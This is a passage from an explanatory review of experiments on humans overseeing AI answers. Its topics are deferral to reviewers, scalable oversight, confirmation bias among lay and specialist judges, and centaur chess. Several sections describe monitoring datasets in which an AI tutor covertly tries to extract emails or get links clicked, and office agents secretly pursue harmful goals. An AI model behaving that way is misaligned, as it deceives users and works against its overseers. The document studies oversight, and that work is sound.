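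The real rules captured so little of this partly because the model's low confidence did not pick out questions that people answered better than it did. Xu and colleagues looked separately at the questions on which the model was least confident within each dataset, 122 of them in the test portion. The model was right on 37.7% of these, individual reviewers on 28.4%, and the reviewers' majority vote on 35.2%. Passing all 122 to the majority vote would have reduced the number of right answers from 46 to 43. The majority vote's deficit shrank from 19 points to 2.5 on these questions, but the model stayed ahead, whereas in the fact-checking study the reviewers overtook the AI on the hard cases.

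### Suspicious transcripts

The model was right on 77% of the 306 transcripts, but its confidence scores did not distinguish those from the ones it got wrong. Every score that Xu and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level. Across 191 questions from eight datasets, the best score had an AUROC of 0.81, which is good.

In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click a link, run some code or supply an email address. Reviewers were slightly more accurate than the model, at 83.3% to 81.7%, and the two made almost entirely different mistakes, so people might have had more to contribute here than anywhere else. They noticed social manipulation, such as a conversation drifting towards a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats such as disguised links. Yet sending the model's uncertain cases to people left accuracy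 on these transcripts at 81.7%, the same as the model alone.

Both AUROC figures need a caveat. The 0.81 comes from pooling easy and hard datasets. A score that is higher on easy datasets than on hard ones will do well on the pooled data, even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within any single dataset.

The chance-level figure may partly reflect bad labels, since a confidence score cannot predict labeling errors. The transcripts that contributed most to the figure show AI agents doing office tasks while pursuing a hidden harmful goal. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as suspicious only if the agent achieved that goal, so a reader who spotted a failed attempt was marked wrong. The third study later found a transcript from this source in which the agent had done what the model flagged it for, although the transcript was labeled innocent.

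### Tasks on which models often fail

The third study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The team looked for tasks that resemble overseeing AI and on which a screening model scored below 70%. Reviewers had to decide, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Three people from Prolific answered each question unaided, and three more answered it with each of two forms of assistance.

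People were nearly as accurate as the models on these questions. The reviewers' most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet's answer was right 65.3% of the time. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often each was right when the other was right or wrong.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Reviewers wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

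The opportunity is 12.7%, so an oracle router would reach 78.0%. Shi and colleagues call the 15.5% the risk, because using the human answer on those questions would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A routing rule beats the model only if it picks more questions from the 12.7% than from the 15.5%.

The opportunity depends on how far people and models make the same mistakes:

opportunity = (people's accuracy × model's error rate) − shared error

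Shared error here is the covariance between the two parties' mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the opportunity would be 62.5% × 34.7%, or 21.7%. The actual opportunity was 12.7%, so shared error reduced it by nine percentage points.

Two models' mistakes overlap more than a model's and a person's do. The correlation between the reviewers' mistakes and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On the test questions, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and the reviewers would have reached 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, despite being slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. This is the best evidence in the three studies for keeping people involved,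 since it shows that a less accurate reviewer can be more useful than a more accurate one. The overlap varies a lot by task, though. Byun and Wilder also found very different correlations on different forecasting tasks, but they compared the size of numerical errors, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 0.41.

Part of the 12.7% is luck, however. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would be right on about half of the model's errors on them. An oracle router would capture all of these lucky guesses, which no real rule could do because nothing about the questions or answers would indicate which guesses were right. The 12.7% is therefore an upper limit on what people could add, and their knowledge probably accounts for only part of it.

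### How much the routing rules gained

Shi and colleagues tested three rules for choosing between a human's answer and a model's. The first used whichever answer had the higher confidence, and the second used the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The third predicted from both confidence scores how likely each answer was to be right. They applied the rules to 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human–model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

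That average is harsh on routing in some ways and lenient in another. The "better party" is whichever of the two did better on that dataset, which a designer might not know beforehand. A dataset with 58 test questions also gets about as much weight as one with 1,227. But choosing the best of three rules after seeing the results favours routing.

The result is slightly better when all 3,163 test questions are pooled. Sonnet alone answered 67.0% correctly. Taking the more confident answer, Sonnet's or an unaided reviewer's, raised this to 67.9%. The gain is statistically significant but less than a tenth of the 12.1 points an oracle would add.

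Nearly all of the gain in Shi and colleagues' study came from two datasets, one of factual questions and one about cultural knowledge. Gains and losses on the other six roughly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues also found their gain in fact-checking, and three of the four questions gained by routing in Xu and colleagues' study were factual. People may help by finding information that the model missed or misread, which would explain this pattern. But Shi and colleagues did not record whether their reviewers searched the web, and their models could search on both datasets, so this explanation is a guess.

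### Why the rules missed most of the opportunity

The models' stated confidence and the human reviewers' agreement were both mediocre at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and the degree of agreement among the three reviewers had an AUROC of 0.64. Rescaling the confidence scores to improve calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 0.04 and 0.09 across all questions, but the gap remained between 0.14 and 0.18 within individual datasets. A system deployed on a single kind of task would have the larger gap.

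Whether a model's doubt was a good reason to ask people also depended on the task. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. On the cultural questions, the reviewers alone were right 33 times and Sonnet alone 17 times. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the reviewers alone were right 11 times and Sonnet alone 17 times.

Many useful human answers came on questions where the model showed no uncertainty. On one group of dangerous instructions to a household robot, reviewers correctly refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the reviewers accepted. But Sonnet usually gave the same wrong answer every time. On the test questions, the first rule left 39 correct human refusals unused because Sonnet's answers were unanimous. Adjusting a threshold does little to find confident errors like these.

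A router could instead predict how well people will do. Shi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to predict whether a human would answer a question correctly, and it reached an AUROC of 0.61 within individual datasets. The same model reached 0.73 when trained to predict whether its own answers were right. The formula for deferral gives equal weight to *h* and *m*, but at present *h* seems harder to predict for a single case.

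They also tried routing questions by content. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people did better on simple factual look-ups and on spotting social manipulation, so Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for a language model, which chose whether to use the human answer or the AI's for each question. This did about one point worse than using the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either the patterns were too weak or they did not carry over to new tasks.

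### When reviewers see the model's candidate answers

Both later studies tried to improve the reviewers' answers by showing them the model's. Besides a method that splits questions into subtasks, Xu and colleagues tested "top-2 assistance", in which reviewers saw the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. On the low-confidence questions, reviewers' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The accuracy of their majority vote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, which is one more correct answer than the model gave on the 122 questions.

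With help, individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, and reviewers did adopt a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But people did no worse on the model's errors than they had unaided, whereas people shown full verdicts by Jain and colleagues did do worse. The problem is that most of the improvement came from people agreeing with answers the model already had right.

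Shi and colleagues did find a loss when they showed reviewers three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without confidence figures. They were testing whether seeing alternatives would help people recognise a wrong leading answer. Reviewers' overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. The opportunity therefore shrank from 12.7% to about 7.1%.

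The right answer was often among the candidates shown to reviewers. In the deception dataset, when Sonnet's leading candidate was wrong but another was right, reviewers who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one transcript, a trading agent told its manager about an insider tip. The correct verdict was "not deceptive", because the message disclosed the tip, and all three unaided reviewers reached it. Sonnet listed both verdicts with a rationale for each. All three assisted reviewers chose "deceptive", though they reported less confidence on average than the unaided reviewers.

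Routing makes this worse. When a rule keeps the model's answer on most questions, how people do on the model's errors matters more than their improvement at agreeing with its right answers. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, routing to assisted reviewers was 7.2 points less accurate than routing to unaided ones.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues recruited for each condition in separate studies and could not show that they had assigned people at random. The Sonnet that produced the candidates also had no web search, unlike the Sonnet that answered the factual questions on its own. The lack of search probably explains much of a 26-point fall in the reviewers' accuracy on one factual dataset, but it can't explain why reviewers also became less likely to recognise dangerous robot plans, where search was irrelevant. Their accuracy on one detailed set of these plans fell from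 89.7% to 81.2%.

### Why the three studies do not show a trend

Read in order, the studies seem to show that deferral loses value as models improve. The table gives each study's main result, using its most accurate model and the votes of unaided reviewers.

| Study | Model | Questions scored | Model alone | People alone | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
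| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3,163 | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% |

But the tasks changed along with the models. The first study had a single task and an AI trained specially for it. The second mixed puzzles and expert-level science with reading and fact-finding, and lay reviewers had little chance of answering much of it correctly. The third left out tasks on which the screening model did well, which helps explain why people almost matched Sonnet and why the opportunity was larger than in the second study. The larger opportunity is therefore not evidence that newer models leave more for people to correct. The first study also used the same questions to choose its threshold and to score the results, while the other two used separate questions.

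The accuracy of people alone also depends on panel size, with larger panels voting more accurately. Shi and colleagues discovered this by accident when older data gave one of their unaided groups about seven answers per question, compared with about three in the assisted groups. The extra votes alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the team removed them.

Almost all the reviewers were lay people. A chemist would do better than a Prolific worker on a chemistry question, so the two later studies probably understate what specialists could add. They may also overstate what people in general could add to a stronger model. Shi and colleagues rejected several promising datasets because models already scored 95% or more on them, which was the most common reason for rejection. That choice makes sense in a study of human contributions, since people can't correct more errors than the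 model makes, but it removes the tasks on which models are furthest ahead.

None of the studies therefore tests a task on which an AI outperforms every available person. The fact-checking study could not have done so, because it treated the answers of trained human raters as correct. An AI that noticed something all three raters had missed would have been marked wrong. Jain and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because experts will find it harder to supply reliable answers as models improve.

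### The wider experimental record

Older and broader research supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of them with AI systems that predate today's language models. On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) below the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better.

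The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the agents extracted 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35.

Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The other nine-tenths can't show whether leaving the person out would have worked better still. The gap between −0.23 and −0.35 doesn't show that combinations are getting worse, because the two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments and the results within each vary widely. Choosing the better party after seeing the results also biases both figures downwards, because the combination is then compared with a score that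 luck may have raised.

Both analyses cover many ways of working together, including plain deferral. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task did better, relative to the stronger party alone, than combinations without such a division. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

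## Experiments in which people judge answers they could not produce

The reviewers in the routing experiments had to answer the questions themselves, but supervising a model may only require noticing when its answer is wrong.

Whether noticing errors is enough depends on how often the model makes them. Take questions with two possible answers, so that rejecting one means choosing the other. Let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then:

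change in accuracy = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones adds 8 points to the accuracy of a model that errs 30% of the time. The same reviewer takes 7 points away from a model that errs 5% of the time, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake.

### The sandwiching design

Researchers cannot score reviewers on questions that nobody can answer correctly. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this problem, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from specialists, who then mark the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice,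 without consulting clinicians or medical books. If they succeed, specialists might be able to use the same method on a model that outperforms them. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, simplified test at Anthropic that used existing answer keys in place of live experts. The two tasks were MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Participants answered 100 questions while chatting with a model and another 100 on their own.

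| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than either they or the model did alone, by about ten points or more. Bowman and colleagues thought the participants' ways of questioning the model had helped. On MMLU, participants asked about each option separately in a fresh conversation and looked for inconsistencies. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

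The experiment had only five people per task, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer on each because that person had beaten the model unaided. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which nobody supervising a system beyond human ability could do. This feedback probably made little difference to the scores, since participants were on average only 0.7% more accurate in the second half of their work.

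### Answering what one knows and following the model on the rest

From a later look at the transcripts, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that the gain on MMLU has a simpler explanation: people often answered what they knew and followed the model on the rest. Participants did best when they did not consult the model at all. They sent it an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. If cross-examination were producing the right answers, longer conversations should have led to them more often.

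A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. If people guess among four options whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they answered those questions themselves and copied the model on the other 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly their actual score. This calculation probably overstates the strategy's score, because the model was probably weaker on questions that people also found hard. The transcripts are not conclusive either, since hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more errors, however well people judged the model's replies.

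If the explanation is right, the gain was temporary. The strategy is deferral with the person choosing the cases, and the person never has to judge whether an unfamiliar answer is right. The gain over the model alone is therefore the share of questions the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate on those questions. In the calculation above, that is 43% × 43%, or 18 points. If the model got 95% of those questions right, the gain would be about two points, and it would disappear if the person were wrong about one in 20 of the things they thought they knew. Once the model knows everything the person knows, there is no gain.

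The explanation does not fit the reading task, because nobody could know the answers beforehand and Recchia and colleagues found no relation in that task between conversation length and success. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they had asked the model for quotations from the story, or searched the text for names the model had mentioned, and then read those passages. The model found the passage and the person checked it, which is much closer to real supervision. This worked because both had the text containing the answer, and any college-educated reader could understand it.

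### Harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that participants would rarely be able to answer themselves. The first covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people from Prolific answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

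Participants scored 55% at first and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below what they would have scored by always accepting its answer. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers reached 73%, and the others reached 69%. This difference could be due to chance, but those who read both arguments did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong. Formal debate between models extends this idea. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised lay judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help.

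*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the Recchia paper, gives enough detail to apply the formula at the start of this section. The model was wrong on one of each participant's questions, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) ended up with the right answer to that question. But participants also failed to accept about 18% of the model's right answers. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants lost more right answers than they gained, and their accuracy was about four points lower than the model's.

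In 20 of the 72 cases where participants caught an error, the model had given a different answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by approaching the question from several directions. Some lay people can therefore catch errors in a subject they don't know. But as Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions will not work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent or one skilled at deceiving people.

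The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each judged 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without any other AI. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check its answer.

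Participants with this guidance scored 73%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. The guidance was not very good. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50.0% and 58.3%. Scores in the main groups varied much less and stayed close to the 75% that anyone would get by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. Ten people are too few to prove much, and they were not randomly assigned to this condition. Still, lay people with a search engine were apparently about as accurate as GPT-4 on these questions. Their research could have been a useful second opinion, but most people who saw GPT-4's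 answer first seem to have ended up repeating it.

### Confirmation bias

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Participants knew the AI was usually right, and when they found nothing against its answer, many took that as support. One wrote of a wrong answer: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

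Someone who researches an answer and finds nothing against it can reasonably become more confident in it. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75% sure of every answer, and research exposes 30% of the wrong ones but never casts doubt on a right one. The reviewer should then be about 81% sure of each answer that survives. But confidence in the exposed answers drops to zero, so average confidence in the wrong answers falls from 75% to about 57%. In general, someone who weighs evidence correctly becomes, on average, less sure of false answers. The participants became more sure of them, so they must have given too much weight to what they found, or to having found nothing. They did gain less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so the research was of some use. A bonus of $15 per right answer, which the later participants received, did not prevent the effect.

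These experiments used models from 2023 and lay judges, and Recchia and colleagues say little can be learned from their results about more elaborate methods of oversight. The judges also chose between only two options, so anyone who recognised that one was wrong had found the right one. This format therefore cannot show whether people are better at rejecting answers than at producing them.

### Specialists as judges

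Doctors judging newer models catch some errors, but usually too few to improve on the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then answered again after seeing an AI system's answer and passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited. The system was built on Meta's Llama 4. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but by the published counts the AI was right 87.5% of the time on the same questions. The doctors failed to adopt a correct AI answer 61 times after getting the question wrong themselves, and they kept their own correct answer 31 times when the AI was wrong.

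The doctors also rated whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others, so the doctors could tell which answers were more doubtful. But rejecting the doubtful answers would help only if the doctors were right on more than 65.8% of the same questions.

Doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a passage supported it. This suggests that such passages misled them, but the numbers are small, and doctors already inclined to switch might have read the passages more charitably. The lay fact-checkers whom Jain and colleagues gave evidence without a verdict did not have this problem, perhaps because no suggested answer biased their reading.

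Doctors who received a written critique from the AI did not outscore it either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see GPT-4's analysis of a case before or after forming their own. GPT-4 then compared the two analyses and criticised both, automatically for the second group and on request for the first. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section, based on only 30 answers, so the trial can't establish which approach was best.

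Clinicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw it first, which is evidence that seeing it first was not the main problem. But the transcripts suggest that GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis drew on the clinician's answers, so this group may not have received a true second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews this trial and two earlier ones with GPT-4. Doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in any of the three. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

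Reviewers who can produce the right answer themselves may still accept a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The AI was simulated and its errors were frequent. With a real system that errs once in a hundred cases, reviewers would see a much longer run of right answers before the first mistake.

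Specialists who spot an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors researchers planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings about as rarely after seeing a planted error as after seeing a correct output. At these detection and false-alarm rates, an objection is more likely to be right than wrong only if the AI errs in more than about 18.5% of cases. If it errs in 5%, about four out of five objections are false alarms. Such objections could still be worth a second look, but overruling the AI because of them would make the results worse.

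### Where people did catch errors

Experts can judge a proof more easily when someone else points out the suspected flaw. In 2026 OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing mathematics, examined eleven preprints released by OpenAI, each on a central research problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it found a significant mistake in every preprint, and OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. To confirm a mistake, an expert has to follow the disputed step and what depends on it, which can be far easier than writing the proof or searching all of it for errors.

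A few months earlier, *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tested several chatbots on economics papers containing errors. The chatbots could follow an objection and do the algebra once someone had pointed to the flaw, but they did not decide on their own that a result was wrong. OSVerify shows that AI can now find errors itself, at least in mathematics.

An expert who relies on such critiques will still miss whatever the critics miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes a case in which OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. The three clean reviews were much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than a confirmed objection is that a proof is wrong.

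Scientists also recognise good criticisms that their colleagues did not think of. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 specialists judged human and AI reviews of 82 papers from the Nature group of journals. One wrote of a comment by Claude: "This is a good point that was missed by the human reviewers." *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, against 48.2% for the best-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were less often correct than the human ones, so a reader has to pick out the correct ones. How well the specialists did this is unknown, because their own verdicts were the standard of correctness, whereas a sandwiching experiment would have needed people with more expertise to check them.

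*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A heart specialist, for example, may be unable to diagnose a patient but still know that the heart is not the cause. Such judgments can be used to estimate a model's error rate even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong options at random. When the model answers wrongly, its answer will be the excluded option a third of the time. So if experts have ruled out 5% of the model's answers, about 15% of its answers are wrong.

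The method is weaker for individual cases, where it catches only one error in three. The estimate also depends on experts choosing at random which wrong option to exclude. If they tend to exclude the most obviously wrong one, which a good model rarely picks, the model will look more accurate than it is.

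## What happened to human input in fields where machines pulled ahead

The accuracy formula and the model by Amin and colleagues both imply that if a machine keeps improving and the people working with it do not, human input first raises the machine's accuracy, then makes no difference, and finally lowers it. Each experiment described so far covers one point in this process. Chess offers a longer record because people have played with computer help since 1998, and every game has a definite result.

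### Freestyle chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. A year later Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which both players consult a computer. This led to freestyle chess, in which entrants may use any help they like, including chess programs (called engines), databases and other people. Players call a person or team that works with engines a centaur. Engines can also enter alone, so the tournaments directly compare centaurs with engines playing by themselves.

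The best-known result comes from the first of eight freestyle tournaments that the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored between 2005 and 2008. When four players were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two American amateurs with three computers had won, beating teams of strong grandmasters. The amateurs had ordinary club players' US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, had already failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*.

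One knockout tournament can't establish that skill in using machines matters more than skill at chess, though people often cite this story to show it. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence. It compared the same players' results in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments, and found that skill at playing with engines was unrelated to ordinary chess skill, or even negatively related.

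Centaurs did well in later tournaments too. About 30 engines played alone in one held during the 2006 football World Cup, and ChessBase reported that none reached the final. The next year, a 32-processor machine playing alone won a qualifying event with 112 entrants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But four centaur teams took the top places in the final, Nickel reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

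The results are less one-sided when judged by the quality of the moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 centaur performances from the eight tournaments and 849 by engines alone from the same years. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but just under half when they were ranked by average error size. Many of the engines' best scores for error size came from test matches with more thinking time, which may explain the difference.

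### When the advantage ended

In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that chess engines playing alone were catching up with centaurs, humans who play with an engine's help, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages*. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported on a tournament of 30 entrants that Nickel was directing. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines alone and led by 53.5 points to 42.5.

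Centaurs had the white pieces, and therefore the first move, in more than half of those games. Nickel's figures allow a breakdown by colour.

| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

With both colours weighted equally, the centaurs scored 54.4%, a lead of about 30 points on the Elo chess rating scale. If the two sides had been equally strong, luck would have produced a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

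Differences in hardware further complicate the comparison. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine on machines with 16 and 20 processor cores. In 30 games against centaurs, it won four, lost four and drew 22. The centaurs' whole lead came from their games against other engines. Most entrants also had two computers running for analysis, so some of the apparent benefit of human input may have come from the second computer. A centaur did win the tournament, though. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams and his helpers scored 20.5 points from 29 games, one point more than the next centaur.

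Nickel thought people helped by choosing openings that suited them, comparing engines that disagreed and deciding which positions deserved longer analysis. They also lost time, made operating mistakes and interrupted engines that would have found a good move if left alone. In one game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it no better than a draw. Günes trusted them and exchanged pieces into a level endgame. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes just to rank the check first.

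By 2017 the centaurs had lost their lead. An engine called Zor won that year's Ultimate Challenge on a tie-break, and the best centaur came third. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by a competitor using the pseudonym Ozymandias, reports that over the first 20 games Zor had three wins and 17 draws, and the best centaur had two wins and 18 draws.

A difference of one win is almost no evidence of whether Zor or the best centaur was stronger. Two of Zor's opponents were rated more than 200 points below it, and the second repeated the first's losing line for 26 moves. The best centaur's player later complained on the same forum that the tie-break rules had cost thousands of dollars in prize money. The server's records of who was playing as a centaur also contained errors.

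The figures leave out the harm done by mouse slips, because Ozymandias counted games decided by one as draws unless the win was already clear. That is reasonable for judging the quality of analysis, but it removes a disadvantage of involving a person, since centaurs enter their moves by hand and engines playing alone do not. With about 89% of games drawn, a single slip could decide a prize.

The players disagreed about how much people still contributed. Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, thought a centaur (a person playing with an engine's help) was still better than an engine alone, but by a "negligible" margin. In the same discussion, Patrik Schoupal, one of the most successful centaurs, wrote that people could no longer suggest anything the engines "don't already see". Another competitor insisted that a person could still steer the game towards an attack by choosing among moves the engines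 rated about equally.

The centaurs' advantage was therefore visible in 2005–2008, slight and uncertain in 2014, and undetectable by 2017. This roughly fits the writer Gwern's often-repeated remark, quoted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs*, that the centaur era "lasted barely a decade". Gwern also expected the human partner to become a "net liability", but the tournaments' only evidence for this is incidents such as mouse slips. A careful centaur has little reason to do much worse than the engine, because it can always play the engine's move. A system that defers to a person lacks this protection, because it withholds its own answer.

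Chess engines are now far stronger than any person playing alone. TechSpot puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points lower would score about one point in 100 games. However, engine and human ratings come from separate pools and are only loosely comparable.

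### What people still add in correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines, so both sides in its world championship are normally centaurs (humans playing with engines). The CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32 finals, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives those of the 33rd.

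| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 68.6% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |

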